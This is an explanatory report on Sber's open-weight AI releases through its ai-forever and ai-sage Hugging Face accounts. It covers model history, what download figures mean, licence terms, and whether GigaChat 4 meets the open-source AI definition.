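# ai-forever and Sber's open release of AI models

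## What ai-forever is and how Sber's open releases grew

ai-forever is the account through which Sber, Russia's largest bank, gives away AI models, datasets and program code. The Russian state holds a majority of Sber's shares. Besides banking, Sber runs a large technology business, and much of the work on ai-forever comes from a subsidiary that went by SberDevices and later took the name SaluteDevices.

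The account exists on two websites. Hugging Face, a US-based site, lets organisations and individuals publish AI models and datasets for download. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, does the same for program code. Both sites keep a public log of changes, and each entry (a "commit") shows its date and the name of the account that made it. These logs are the best evidence for parts of ai-forever's history.

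People mostly download model weights from Hugging Face. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and train it further, and the publisher can't switch it off. A model with downloadable weights is called open-weight, even if the publisher keeps the training data and training code private.

### Whose account it is

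On Hugging Face, ai-forever appears to be a personal account. In April 2025 its profile had the PRO badge of a paying individual, a count of the accounts it followed, and a field for the organisations it belonged to. One of these is RussianNLP, a non-profit group page for work on the Russian language, which in June 2026 still listed ai-forever as a member alongside several of the researchers who built the models. SberDevices has a company page on Hugging Face, but it holds only one speech-recognition model and one dataset. Visitors can't tell who uploads to ai-forever because personal accounts, unlike company pages, don't show members.

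GitHub classes ai-forever as an organisation. Ecosyste.ms' *Russian GPT-3 models*, an entry in an index of open-source code, reproduces the account's description of itself as a non-profit located in Armenia with members from all over the world. The description doesn't mention Sber, but other sources show the connection. The page for ai-forever's *ruBert-base*, one of the older models, credits the SberDevices team with the training. *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023), the main paper on the early models, has thirteen authors, all of whom did the work while at SaluteDevices.

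### What the account holds

The oldest releases are encoders, which turn text into numerical representations that developers can use for tasks such as sorting reviews or detecting insults. ruBERT learns by guessing hidden words, while ruELECTRA learns by spotting which words a smaller model has replaced. These models are small by present standards. ruBERT comes in versions with 178 million and 427 million parameters, and the smallest ruELECTRA has 42 million.

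Text generators learn by predicting the next token, usually a word or part of one. ruGPT-3 does this for Russian, and its larger successor, ruGPT-3.5, has 13 billion parameters. mGPT covers 61 languages and has 23 offshoots, each for a single language. The selection is unusual because it includes languages such as Kalmyk, for which few other developers had any reason to train a model. Ecosyste.ms also lists Bashkir, Buryat, Chuvash, Mari, Tuvan and Yakut, along with Ukrainian, Kazakh and other languages of the former Soviet Union.

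Some models combine the jobs of the encoders and the generators, reading one text and writing another. FRED-T5-XL, with 1.74 billion parameters, was the largest and strongest of the early ones. Zmitrovich and colleagues report that it scored 75.2 overall on Russian SuperGLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, compared with 71.1 for a model from the Russian technology company Yandex, 56.0 for Google's multilingual mT5-large and 81.1 for humans. ruGPT-3 Large scored 50.5, but that comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers trained FRED-T5 further on the tasks before testing it and tested ruGPT-3 without such training.

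Much of the rest is more specialised. SAGE is a group of spelling correctors, among them RuM2M100-1.2B and T5-large-spell. FRIDA is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that a program can find other texts with a similar meaning. ai-forever's *SentenceEmbedders* collection contains FRIDA and three older embedding models. The account also publishes tests for other people's models. LIBRA tests how well a model handles long Russian texts, and ruMTEB measures embedding models on material such as film reviews, news headlines and scientific abstracts. POLLUX includes judge models, which grade the answers of other models. Kandinsky is a family of models that make images and, in later versions, video from a written description.

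By June 2026 ai-forever had sorted part of this material into ten collections, the same ten as in March. The most recent update was to *FiMMIA*, on 28 November 2025. This is consistent with the shift of Sber's largest releases to other accounts, but it doesn't prove that ai-forever has become inactive, since a new model need not go into a collection.

### From ruGPT-3 to the change of name

Sber's open releases began with ruGPT-3, a Russian counterpart of OpenAI's GPT-3. By May 2021, the models were available and outside researchers had written a paper about using them to remove abuse from Russian text. Sber trained them on its own supercomputer, Christofari. The Large version, with 760 million parameters, took about two weeks on 128 graphics processors, then a few days on 16 to adapt it to longer texts. The larger XL version took about ten days on 256. The Russian models used GPT-3's design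 but were a small fraction of the size of OpenAI's model, which had 175 billion parameters.

ai-forever was uploading to Hugging Face by June 2021, when the account was called sberbank-ai. The first entries for its *ru-clip* (2021), a model that matches pictures with Russian captions, date from that month.

On 6 April 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US Treasury put full blocking sanctions on Sberbank. These freeze a company's US assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. The Treasury also named 42 Sberbank subsidiaries, according to the law firm Willkie's briefing *US issues new Russia-related sanctions, general licenses and a new EO* (2022). OFAC, the Treasury office in charge, allowed until just after midnight on 13 April to wind up existing dealings.

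GitHub's removals began that same day, according to Russian media reports cited in Nexa's *GitHub suspends accounts of Russian devs at sanctioned companies*. Vumetric's *GitHub suspends accounts of Russian devs at sanctioned companies* (2022) reported on 16 April that GitHub first disabled the code of Sberbank Technology and Sberbank AI Lab, then removed both accounts. GitHub also suspended dozens of individual developers, some of whom said they had no link to a sanctioned company. The first removals coincided with the Treasury's deadline, so GitHub was probably acting on the sanctions, though the timing doesn't prove it.

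GitHub seems not to have removed the account that became ai-forever. Gizchina's *GitHub Accounts in Russia Blocked* lists the addresses of three blocked corporate accounts, and sberbank-ai is not among them. mGPT provides better evidence. Its GitHub repository (the folder that holds a project's code) dates from 21 April 2022, eight days after the removals began, and an early version of the model's description, sberbank-ai's *Multilingual GPT model*, links to it under the name sberbank-ai. So Sber's researchers were still opening new projects on GitHub under the bank's name after GitHub had removed two of the bank's other accounts. Hugging Face didn't stop them either, since the log for ai-forever's *mGPT* (2022) shows uploads on 20 and 21 April.

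The removed lab may well be the group behind sb-ai-lab, a GitHub account with a shortened version of the lab's name, but the account's page gives no history. The account now publishes LightAutoML, a tool that builds prediction models automatically.

The bank's name disappeared from the Hugging Face account about a year later, most probably on 4 or 5 April 2023. In the log of the online demo for ai-forever's *Kandinsky2.1* (2023), several entries from 4 April carry the name sberbank-ai, and every entry from 5 April onwards carries ai-forever. The entries with the old name are better evidence of the date, because Hugging Face can show an account's new name on old entries, as it does for the uploads of 2021 and 2022 and for one entry from 4 April. The old name would probably not appear on entries from 4 April unless the account still had that name.

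The name probably changed from sberbank-ai to ai-forever on GitHub before it did on Hugging Face. The instructions for Kandinsky 2.1, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, point to ai-forever for the code and to sberbank-ai for the Hugging Face page, as one would expect if they were written between the two changes.

The logs don't explain the new name. The most obvious explanation is sanctions, though a year is a long time to wait if those of April 2022 were the trigger. The old name also drew objections. In *Ethical issue(s)*, an undated complaint on Hugging Face, a user called BrainInACat argued that the site should not admit an account named sberbank-ai at all, but one user's complaint doesn't show why Sber acted.

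### From research models to GigaChat

The 2023 releases were larger. The paper *Kandinsky* (2023) describes a 3.3-billion-parameter image model whose code and weights are public. That year Sber also published ruGPT-3.5, which has 13 billion parameters, about seventeen times as many as ruGPT-3 Large.

By then Sber also had a commercial product, GigaChat, which comprised a family of language models and the chatbot and paid services built on them. When Sber began to publish GigaChat weights, it used a separate Hugging Face account, ai-sage. It uploaded the files for *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct-bf16* there in mid-December 2024. "Instruct" means the model was trained further to follow instructions, while a base model only continues text.

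GigaChat is a mixture of experts, which means it contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The name GigaChat-20B-A3B indicates that the model has 20 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Every later GigaChat uses the same naming scheme. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active part largely determines how much computation each token takes.

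Sber made a much larger release in November 2025. Its announcement, carried in Mid-East.Info's *Europe's largest open-source release*, covered two GigaChat models, Ultra Preview and Lightning, as well as the speech-recognition model GigaAM-v3 and the whole Kandinsky 5.0 family of image and video models. All of them came under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use (Business Report, 2025). Ultra Preview has 702 billion parameters with 36 billion active, according to the file names in ai-sage's *GigaChat3* collection, so the largest open GigaChat had grown thirty-five-fold in total size within a year. Lightning is much smaller, with 10 billion parameters and 1.8 billion active.

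Three more generations followed in 2026. GigaChat 3.1 appeared between March and July, again in two sizes. According to its description, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* is recommended for clusters of machines, while ai-sage's *GigaChat3.1 10B A1.8B* is the compact version.

GigaChat 3.5, released in July, has 432 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active, which makes it smaller than the previous autumn's Ultra Preview. Its designers wanted it to process long texts more efficiently. A standard model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and the memory this requires grows with the length of the text. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* explains that some layers of the new model keep a form of this full comparison, while the others use linear attention, a method that avoids the growth in memory. The release also included more than most do. ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5* collection contains the base model and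 a set of checkpoints, snapshots saved during training that are useful mainly to people who study how models learn.

Sber presented GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, its annual conference in Moscow. Faisal (2026) reports in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* that the model has 708 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and can take in about a million tokens at once. Sber built it to carry out long tasks on its own. According to the company's press release on ITWeb, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), it can work in the background for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps. A second model, GigaChat 4 37B, is for people who lack the hardware to run the first, and has a much narrower licence.

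| Date | Model | Parameters | Hugging Face account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By May 2021 | ruGPT-3 Large | 760 million | sberbank-ai, now ai-forever |
| April 2022 | mGPT | 1.3 billion | sberbank-ai, now ai-forever |
| April 2023 | Kandinsky 2.1 | 3.3 billion | ai-forever (renamed that week) |
| 2023 | ruGPT-3.5 | 13 billion | ai-forever |
| December 2024 | GigaChat-20B-A3B | 20 billion (3 billion active) | ai-sage |
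| November 2025 | GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | 702 billion (36 billion active) | ai-sage |
| November 2025 | GigaChat 3 Lightning | 10 billion (1.8 billion active) | ai-sage |
| March–July 2026 | GigaChat 3.1 Lightning | 10 billion (1.8 billion active) | ai-sage |
| July 2026 | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 432 billion (28 billion active) | ai-sage |
| November 2026 | GigaChat 4 | 708 billion (41 billion active) | ai-sage |
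| November 2026 | GigaChat 4 37B | 37 billion | ai-sage |

GigaChat 4 has more than 900 times as many parameters in total as ruGPT-3 Large, but only about 54 times as many active parameters, because ruGPT-3 used all of its parameters for every token. Anyone can download either model, but the total matters more for running one at home, because it determines how much space the model takes up. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, ruGPT-3 Large takes up about 1.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. GigaChat 4 takes up about 1.4 terabytes and needs several servers full of specialised chips, or somewhat fewer if it is compressed.

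### Which account holds what

Roughly speaking, ai-forever is for research and ai-sage is for the GigaChat brand. Both accounts have embedding models, FRIDA on ai-forever and GigaEmbeddings on ai-sage, and ai-sage also has the GigaAM speech models. A Sber model's name is therefore a better guide to its account than its type. If the name begins with "Giga", the model is probably on ai-sage.

Kandinsky has been moving off the ai-forever account. The weights of version 3.1 are on ai-forever, according to the instructions for ai-forever's *Kandinsky-3*, but the models in the collection ai-forever's *Kandinsky 5.0* are hosted under another account, kandinskylab. Sber announced the newest generation, Kandinsky 6.5, alongside GigaChat 4, as Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026) reported. According to the press release there, the Kandinsky models that Sber opened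 that day were a different set, SR 2.0.

The code is split similarly on GitHub. ai-forever has the repositories for ruGPT-3, mGPT and the earlier Kandinsky models. Another account, salute-developers, is named after the subsidiary SaluteDevices and has its speech work, including the code for GigaAM. The Russian code host GitVerse mirrors ai-forever's *Kandinsky-3* repository, so a second round of removals on GitHub would not take that project offline.

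## What the download figures count and show

The "Downloads last month" figure on a Hugging Face model page counts requests for certain files. A single program can make thousands of these requests, so the figure does not show how many people downloaded the model.

### How Hugging Face counts a download

The weights take up nearly all of a model's space, and a large model's weights are split into many files. ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct* has 17. A small text file, config.json, describes the model's design, and a program that loads the model normally requests it along with the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts only the requests for config.json, so that a model with 17 weight files isn't counted as 17 downloads.

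The download figure counts both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for details such as its size and version. A program that only checks whether its copy is up to date can therefore add one to the figure, as can a reader who opens config.json without downloading the weights.

Hugging Face counts downloads differently for some models. For image generators built with the diffusers library, including some versions of Kandinsky, it counts a different index file and any weight files at the top level of the folder. For GGUF, a format popular with people who run compressed models on their own computers, it counts every file. ai-sage offers its small GigaChat 3.1 model in GGUF at four levels of compression, so copying the whole folder counts as at least four downloads.

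The displayed figure counts downloads over the last 30 days, so it can fall simply because a busy day has dropped out of that window. A reply in the forum thread *Model download statistics* notes that the API has a separate field for total downloads since the model was created.

The running total of downloads should only rise, but in June 2026 it fell for several well-known models. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user showed that the total for one of Alibaba's Qwen models had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue. Any cumulative total that Sber announces for its models, which is a separate measure from the monthly figures, would therefore mean little without the date and method of counting.

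Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently from model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, the site treats everything fetched from one internet address within five minutes as a single download. The 1,140 downloads that ai-forever showed for its LIBRA test in April 2025 therefore can't be compared with the figures for its models.

### Why the figure differs from the number of users

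Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* says that download figures "are not deduplicated by user". Friedman notes in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the public count also includes automated traffic. Much of the traffic is probably automated. Companies often run models on rented servers that start with an empty disk, so each new server downloads the model again. Software tests do the same. Hugging Face's own hosted service can also raise the count. When jodiak asked in *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?* why an unused private model had 11 downloads, an employee answered that this service was the cause. According to AI World, some people also download a model repeatedly to make it look popular.

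Download figures can also understate use. A company can download a model once and share it internally. Downloads of copies on other sites don't add to the original's count, and copies on Hugging Face have their own counters. thunderbasil's *ru-en-RoSBERTa*, a copy of one of ai-forever's embedding models, had 109 downloads in the month to August 2026. Labelling mistakes can also hide use. In *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a publisher whose models had shown zero downloads for months fixed the counter by removing one tag.

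A reply in the same thread claims that repeat use on one machine doesn't count, because the program finds the model already on the disk. This probably isn't true in general, because Hugging Face's own software normally sends a HEAD request to check a stored copy for changes, and HEAD requests count.

Better data are available mostly to publishers who pay. Hugging Face sells organisations a dashboard with daily and all-time figures and, on its top plan, logs that replace each user's identity with a code. A publisher could use those logs to estimate how many separate users it has. ai-forever probably can't buy either, because it appears to be a personal account.

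### Figures for Sber's models

The table gives downloads over the previous 30 days. A dash means there is no figure for that period.

| Model | Parameters | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | April 2026 | June–July 2026 | August 2026 | Latest likes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ru-en-RoSBERTa | 0.4 billion | 312,000 | – | 33,000 | – | – | 78 |
| sbert_large_nlu_ru | 0.4 billion | 83,700 | – | – | 66,900 | – | 102 |
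| FRIDA | 0.8 billion | 208,000 | – | 645,000 | 146,000 | 126,028 | 140 |
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | – | – | – | 9,220 | – | 270 |
| GigaChat 3 Lightning | 10 billion | – | 4,030 | – | – | – | 60 |
| GigaChat 3.1 Lightning | 10 billion | – | – | – | 2,587 | – | – |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | 702 billion | – | 595 | – | – | – | 85 |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | 702 billion | – | – | – | 195 | – | – |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 432 billion | – | – | – | – | 552 | 71 |

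The first three models are embedding models, and the rest generate text. The late-2025 figures come from ai-forever's undated list of embedding models. Hugging Face omits the year from dates in the current year, and the list shows updates from April and May 2025 without the year. The same page links to a Kandinsky 5.0 collection, so the figures are probably from the last months of 2025. ai-sage's list of GigaChat 3 models includes the year 2025 in its dates and doesn't yet link to GigaChat 3.1, which suggests its figures are from early 2026.

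The April figures come from the *ru-en-RoSBERTa* and *FRIDA* pages of Mixpeek, a software company that republishes Hugging Face's data. Such copies can be out of date, but Mixpeek shows 136 likes for FRIDA, between the 124 of late 2025 and the 140 of June 2026, so its data were probably fairly recent.

The June and July figures for sbert_large_nlu_ru and mGPT come from Hugging Face's record of one user's activity, and FRIDA's comes from another user's saved collection. The other two figures for those months come from the model pages for ai-sage's GigaChat 3.1 Lightning and *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*. The August figures come from ai-forever's *Model Card for FRIDA* and ai-sage's GigaChat 3.5 collection.

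GigaChat 4 has no comparable download figure yet because its counter won't cover a full 30 days until 26 December 2026. Faisal reports that the weights come in three formats. If each format has its own page, as with earlier GigaChat models, the downloads will be split across three pages.

The flagships' download figures are much lower than FRIDA's but not low for Hugging Face. In its spring review of open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra got almost 200 in a single month.

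### Is a small model really 520 times as popular as a flagship?

ru-en-RoSBERTa's 312,000 downloads are about 520 times GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview's 595. The two figures come from different months, though, and ru-en-RoSBERTa's figure is very unstable. Its April count of 33,000 is only about 55 times the GigaChat figure.

The August 2026 figures allow a fairer comparison. FRIDA had 126,028 downloads and GigaChat 3.5 Ultra had 552, a ratio of about 228 to 1. However, the ratio depends on what counts as the model. ai-sage publishes GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on five pages, for different formats and stages of training, and together they had 1,989 downloads, which lowers the ratio to about 63 to 1. That total may be too high, because 1,130 of the downloads were of the GGUF version, and a GGUF model of this size usually comes in several files, each counted as a separate download.

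The small models are well ahead, by a factor of anywhere from about 50 to 500. One explanation is hardware, since few people have the servers a flagship needs. The GigaChat 3 list is a good test of this because it shows a small and a large model of the same generation on the same day. GigaChat 3 Lightning had 4,030 downloads and Ultra Preview had 595, a ratio of about 7 to 1, or 11 to 1 counting all versions of each. Size clearly matters, but it explains far less than the whole gap.

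A model's job seems to matter at least as much. In June 2026 FRIDA had about 16 times as many downloads as mGPT, though they are broadly similar in size. mGPT's age may not explain the gap, because it dates from 2022 and sbert_large_nlu_ru, which is also several years old, had seven times as many downloads. FRIDA and sbert_large_nlu_ru are embedding models, which typically sit inside search systems. Under FRIDA's instructions, users label documents and search queries differently, and a search system has to run the model on both. Each time such a system starts on a new server, it requests the model again without anyone deciding to download it.

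The swings also suggest automated traffic. Monthly downloads of ru-en-RoSBERTa fell by nine-tenths between late 2025 and April 2026, while its likes rose from 63 to 78. FRIDA's downloads tripled over the same period, then fell by more than three-quarters by June. Hundreds of thousands of people are unlikely to have changed their minds so quickly. A few large systems starting, stopping or switching models could produce these swings. A change in how Hugging Face counts downloads could also produce them, given the trouble with its all-time totals that June.

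Size and purpose don't fully explain the differences in downloads. Two closely related models on ai-forever's list, sbert_large_mt_nlu_ru and sbert_large_nlu_ru, have the same size and purpose, but the first had 3,830 downloads when the second had 83,700. Perhaps sbert_large_nlu_ru was named in more tutorials and ready-made code, but the figures aren't enough to confirm that.

Small models also dominate downloads on the rest of Hugging Face. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) attributes about 92% of the 50 largest publishers' downloads to models with under a billion parameters. The ranking changes when researchers count each user only once. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) does this using Hugging Face's internal records, and AI World notes that large models such as DeepSeek-R1 are very popular on that measure. Counting each user once would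 probably also narrow the gap between FRIDA and GigaChat considerably.

The download figures don't show how many people use each model. A single company could download a GigaChat flagship model once and serve thousands of employees with it. But some of the 595 requests for Ultra Preview may have come from people who only looked at config.json, since a full copy takes up roughly 700 gigabytes.

### Likes, followers and GitHub stars

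Any user with a Hugging Face account can like a model with one click, and likes build up over the model's lifetime. Likes are a better sign of human attention than downloads, and ranking models by likes gives a different order. mGPT has the most likes in the table, with 270, but only a small fraction of FRIDA's downloads. The flagship, GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, had more likes than Lightning but far fewer downloads, which suggests that many people noticed it but couldn't run it.

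Follower counts apply to an account as a whole, and the available figures are old. ai-forever had 458 followers around April 2025, while ai-sage, which had begun publishing a few months earlier, had 97 that March.

According to Ecosyste.ms, the ruGPT-3 repository on GitHub had 2,091 stars (similar to likes) and 439 forks (copies of the code under other accounts) in about August 2025. Most of these dated from earlier years, as the repository gained only 50 stars and 7 forks in the latest year on record. Nobody had changed the code for more than three years. Sixty-eight users had opened 98 reports of problems or questions, which is better evidence that people ran the models, but none were opened in that last year.

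### Compressed versions and citations

Outsiders often compress a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. The work this takes varies a lot. In January 2025, mradermacher released *GigaChat-20B-A3B-base-GGUF*, which offers compressed versions of the first open GigaChat model in a range of sizes, the smallest listed at about 7.6 gigabytes. The release's log includes an automatic edit to the description, so this looks like routine conversion and therefore weak evidence of interest in GigaChat.

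voves, in *GigaChat3.5-432B-A28B-NVFP4*, did far more. This user compressed most of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra from 16 bits per parameter to 4, but left the most sensitive parts alone, including those that choose which sub-networks handle each token. The process needs sample texts, and English ones would have represented Russian poorly, so voves assembled 2,000 samples of mostly Russian material. The result had only 220 downloads in the month to August 2026, but it shows that at least one outsider knew the model well and had the hardware to work on it.

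The download count for another version is much harder to believe. PromptLayer's *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B-750-v1-GGUF* (2026), a page in a software company's catalogue, lists 49,000 downloads and 2 likes for a compressed GigaChat 3.1 Lightning that an account called ENOSYS created in April 2026. Sber's own GGUF version had 3,779 downloads in the month to July, according to ai-sage's *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B-GGUF*. An unknown account is unlikely to have attracted 13 times as many people as Sber. More probably, an automated system kept requesting the files, or the number is inflated because every GGUF file counts as a download.

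Citations give limited evidence of research use. The ruGPT-3 repository lists five papers that mention the models and invites readers to add more. Three of the five share an author with Zmitrovich and colleagues' paper on Sber's models, so they don't show much uptake by outsiders. The evidence of outside use is stronger for ruMTEB. Snegirev, Tikhonova and colleagues (2025) report in *The Russian-focused embedders' exploration* that it is part of MTEB, the standard toolkit for testing embedding models, so developers anywhere can run Sber's tests without visiting ai-forever's pages.

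### Comparison with T-Tech

T-Tech, the technology arm of the Russian online bank T-Bank, also publishes open models on Hugging Face. In September 2026 its T-pro-it-2.0, a text generator with 33 billion parameters, had 2,240 monthly downloads and 129 likes. Its download figure was four times GigaChat 3.5 Ultra's for August and slightly below GigaChat 3.1 Lightning's for June. T-pro-it-2.0 is also between the two in size, so the larger models had fewer downloads, as would be expected if hardware were the main limit. Counting all versions, T-pro-it-2.0 had 3,338 downloads and GigaChat 3.5 Ultra had 1,989.

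Sber's and T-Tech's text generators have download figures in the same range. Sber's much larger figures come from its embedding models. FRIDA alone had 56 times as many downloads in August as T-pro-it-2.0 had in September. None of the ten models on T-Tech's front page is an embedding model, though the account has fifteen other models not shown there.

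## What the licences allow and what is withheld

Sber releases most of its models under the MIT licence, which lets a company build them into a product and sell it. The main exception is GigaChat 4 37B, which is free only for individuals' non-commercial use.

### Apache 2.0 and MIT

The code in ru-gpts, the GitHub repository for ruGPT-3, is under the Apache 2.0 licence. A company can use the code commercially, change it and pass it on without publishing its changes. If it passes the code on, it must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files it changed. Apache 2.0 also gives users a licence to any patents that contributors hold on their contributions. A company loses that patent licence if it sues anyone for patent infringement over the code.

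The MIT licence is much shorter and has fewer conditions. A company only has to keep the copyright notice and the licence text in the copies it passes on. It can alter a model, keep the altered version secret and sell access to it. The licence doesn't mention patents. It excludes any warranty, so a company whose GigaChat-based assistant misleads a customer shouldn't expect compensation from Sber.

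Sber was already using the MIT licence in 2023 for ruGPT-3.5, its largest open model at the time. According to prog.world's *Sber opened access to the ruGPT-3.5 model*, the licence allowed developers to put the model, on which Sber based GigaChat, into their own commercial products. The first open GigaChat also uses MIT, and ai-sage lists it on its pages for both *GigaChat-20B-A3B-base* and the instruct model. MIT has no territorial limit, although IT Brief Australia described the group release of November 2025 as an opportunity for organisations within Russia.

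| Release | Licence | Can a company use it commercially? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ru-gpts code | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| ruGPT-3.5 | MIT | Yes |
| GigaChat-20B-A3B, base and instruct | MIT | Yes |
| GigaChat 3, GigaAM-v3 and Kandinsky 5.0 | MIT | Yes |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra and Lightning | MIT | Yes |
| GigaChat 4 (708 billion parameters) | MIT | Yes |
| GigaChat 4 37B | Giga non-commercial licence for individuals | No |

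A licence on code doesn't automatically cover the weights. The ru-gpts code is on GitHub and the weights are on Hugging Face, so a company needs to check the page for the model it wants. If the page states no licence, being able to download the files doesn't give the company permission to sell a product based on them. Copyright law normally reserves that right for the owner, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

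### The licence on GigaChat 4 37B

Local Model Watch's *「GigaChat4-37B-A4B-GGUF」37BのMoEモデル* (2026), an article on a Japanese site about running models locally, gives the licence's name as "giga-noncommercial-for-individuals-1.0". The name limits both who may use the model and what they may use it for. Faisal takes these limits to mean personal research and hobby use. A freelance translator is an individual but probably couldn't use the model for paid work. A company probably couldn't use it even for an internal experiment that earns nothing, because a company isn't an individual.

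Sber's advertising makes this confusing. A paid article, В городе N's *Сбер выпустил самую быструю и эффективную модель линейки GigaChat* (2026), recommends the model to businesses for customer support and for extracting data from documents. It says the model is well suited to a company's own network because it can run on one or two professional graphics cards. But it also says that the weights are for individuals and that businesses will get the model through an API. A company that followed the advice and installed the free weights would be outside the licence unless it had a separate agreement with Sber.

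Universities are in a similar position. The article recommends the model for research, further training and teaching. A student could reasonably experiment with it at home, but a university that installed it on its servers for a course would be relying on a licence written for individuals.

Readers can't tell from the non-commercial label whether an individual may share the model or publish an altered version, because other non-commercial licences differ on this. Creative Commons, which publishes standard licences for text and images, has one non-commercial licence that lets people share adaptations and another that forbids it. Anyone who wants to publish a fine-tuned GigaChat 4 37B therefore has to check the licence's clauses on redistribution and derived models.

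An account called AtomicChat put the compressed version on Hugging Face within about a day of the launch, and Local Model Watch classes it as an unofficial mirror. The copy is still available, but that doesn't show that the licence permits it. The Japanese site left out some of its usual hands-on tests because of the licence.

Companies can do almost anything with the 708-billion-parameter model, which few of them can run, but the licence is narrower for the 37-billion version that would fit on their hardware. They can still use GigaChat 3.1 Lightning, a smaller and weaker model that AI-Radar reports was released under the MIT licence. The newer model's narrower licence doesn't change Lightning's terms.

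### Models based on other developers' work

Sber can license only what it has the rights to. This matters most when it further trains another developer's weights, because the original licence still applies to what Sber reused.

The POLLUX judge uses the architecture of Qwen2, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use with few conditions. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, had its own licence, which required Alibaba's permission for products with more than 100 million monthly users. Anyone who plans to sell a service based on POLLUX should find out which weights the judge started from and read that model's licence as well as Sber's.

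A shared architecture doesn't prove that the weights were shared, though. ai-sage labels GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct "deepseek", and the model's program files are named after DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. But Sber's team describes its own pre-training of the GigaChat models in *GigaChat Family* (2025), and salute-developers states in *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* that Sber trained the next generation from scratch, without foreign base weights. If Sber did train its own weights, DeepSeek's terms could matter for any code that Sber reused, but not for the weights.

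### What Sber publishes and what it keeps

Sber has published more with each recent flagship. ai-sage's GigaChat 3 collection includes a base version of the small Lightning model, but its Ultra Preview entries are the same preview model in two number formats. With GigaChat 3.5, Sber added a base model and intermediate checkpoints for the flagship. Antipov (2026) reports in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* that Sber did the same for GigaChat 4 and also published a technical report.

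The base model is probably the most useful of these to a company with its own AI team. An instruct model already has Sber's choices about tone, refusals and format trained into it, and these are hard to remove cleanly. A team that starts from the base model can make those choices itself. It can run GigaChat 4 with SGLang or vLLM, two open-source programs that many companies already use.

Sber often describes its training methods. The *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* page, for example, explains a change to direct preference optimisation, the stage where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Sber's engineers ran this stage in an 8-bit number format instead of compressing the model to 8 bits afterwards. They found that this recovered the quality that later compression could lose, and that in some cases the 8-bit model beat the 16-bit version while using much less memory. An outside engineer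 could learn from this description, but couldn't repeat the experiment without the answer pairs and the training programs.

Sber publishes neither the training data nor the full training code for GigaChat. It describes the data by type and amount, as it did with ruGPT-3.5. Sber trained that model first on 300 gigabytes of books, scientific articles and public social-media posts, then on another 110 gigabytes that included code, legal documents and Wikipedia, according to prog.world. For GigaChat 4, Antipov reports a target of about 20 trillion tokens, up from about 11 trillion. The tokens come mainly from web pages, program code, electronic documents and mathematical problems, and include texts in Russian, English, Chinese, Arabic, French, German, Japanese and the languages of Russia's peoples.

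A publisher can't tell from the published information about the training data whether Sber used its books. Researchers can't check whether the data included questions from a benchmark, which would inflate the model's score. It is also impossible to trace a false claim or political slant in the model's output back to the texts it came from.

### Is GigaChat 4 open source?

CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), based on information from the bank, describes the model as available to developers as open source under the MIT licence. MIT is an open-source licence, and for ordinary software that would be almost enough to call the release open, because the licence covers the source code a programmer needs to change the program. A model's weights, however, are the product of training, and the licence doesn't give anyone the materials used to produce them.

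The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that they get the parameters, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. GigaChat 4 meets about half of these requirements.

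| What the definition requires | What Sber provides with GigaChat 4 | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom to use, study, modify and share | The MIT licence | Yes |
| Parameters | Final weights, base model and intermediate checkpoints | Yes |
| Code to run the model | Support in SGLang and vLLM | Yes |
| Code to prepare the data and train the model | A description of methods, without the full code | No |
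| A complete description of the data, including its origin, selection and filtering | Types of material, languages and total amount | No |
| A list of public and purchasable datasets, with where to get them | No such list | No |

"Open-weight" is therefore the accurate term. Sber could meet the definition of open-source AI without publishing its training data, but it would need to release the training code, describe the data fully and list the datasets that others can obtain. Some free-software advocates would require the data as well, and GigaChat 4 would also fail that test.

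GigaChat 4 37B's weights are open to download, but the model isn't open source under either the Open Source Initiative's definition for software or its newer one for AI. The software definition already rules out licences that exclude groups of people or fields of use, and this model's licence excludes both companies and commercial work.

### US sanctions and free downloads

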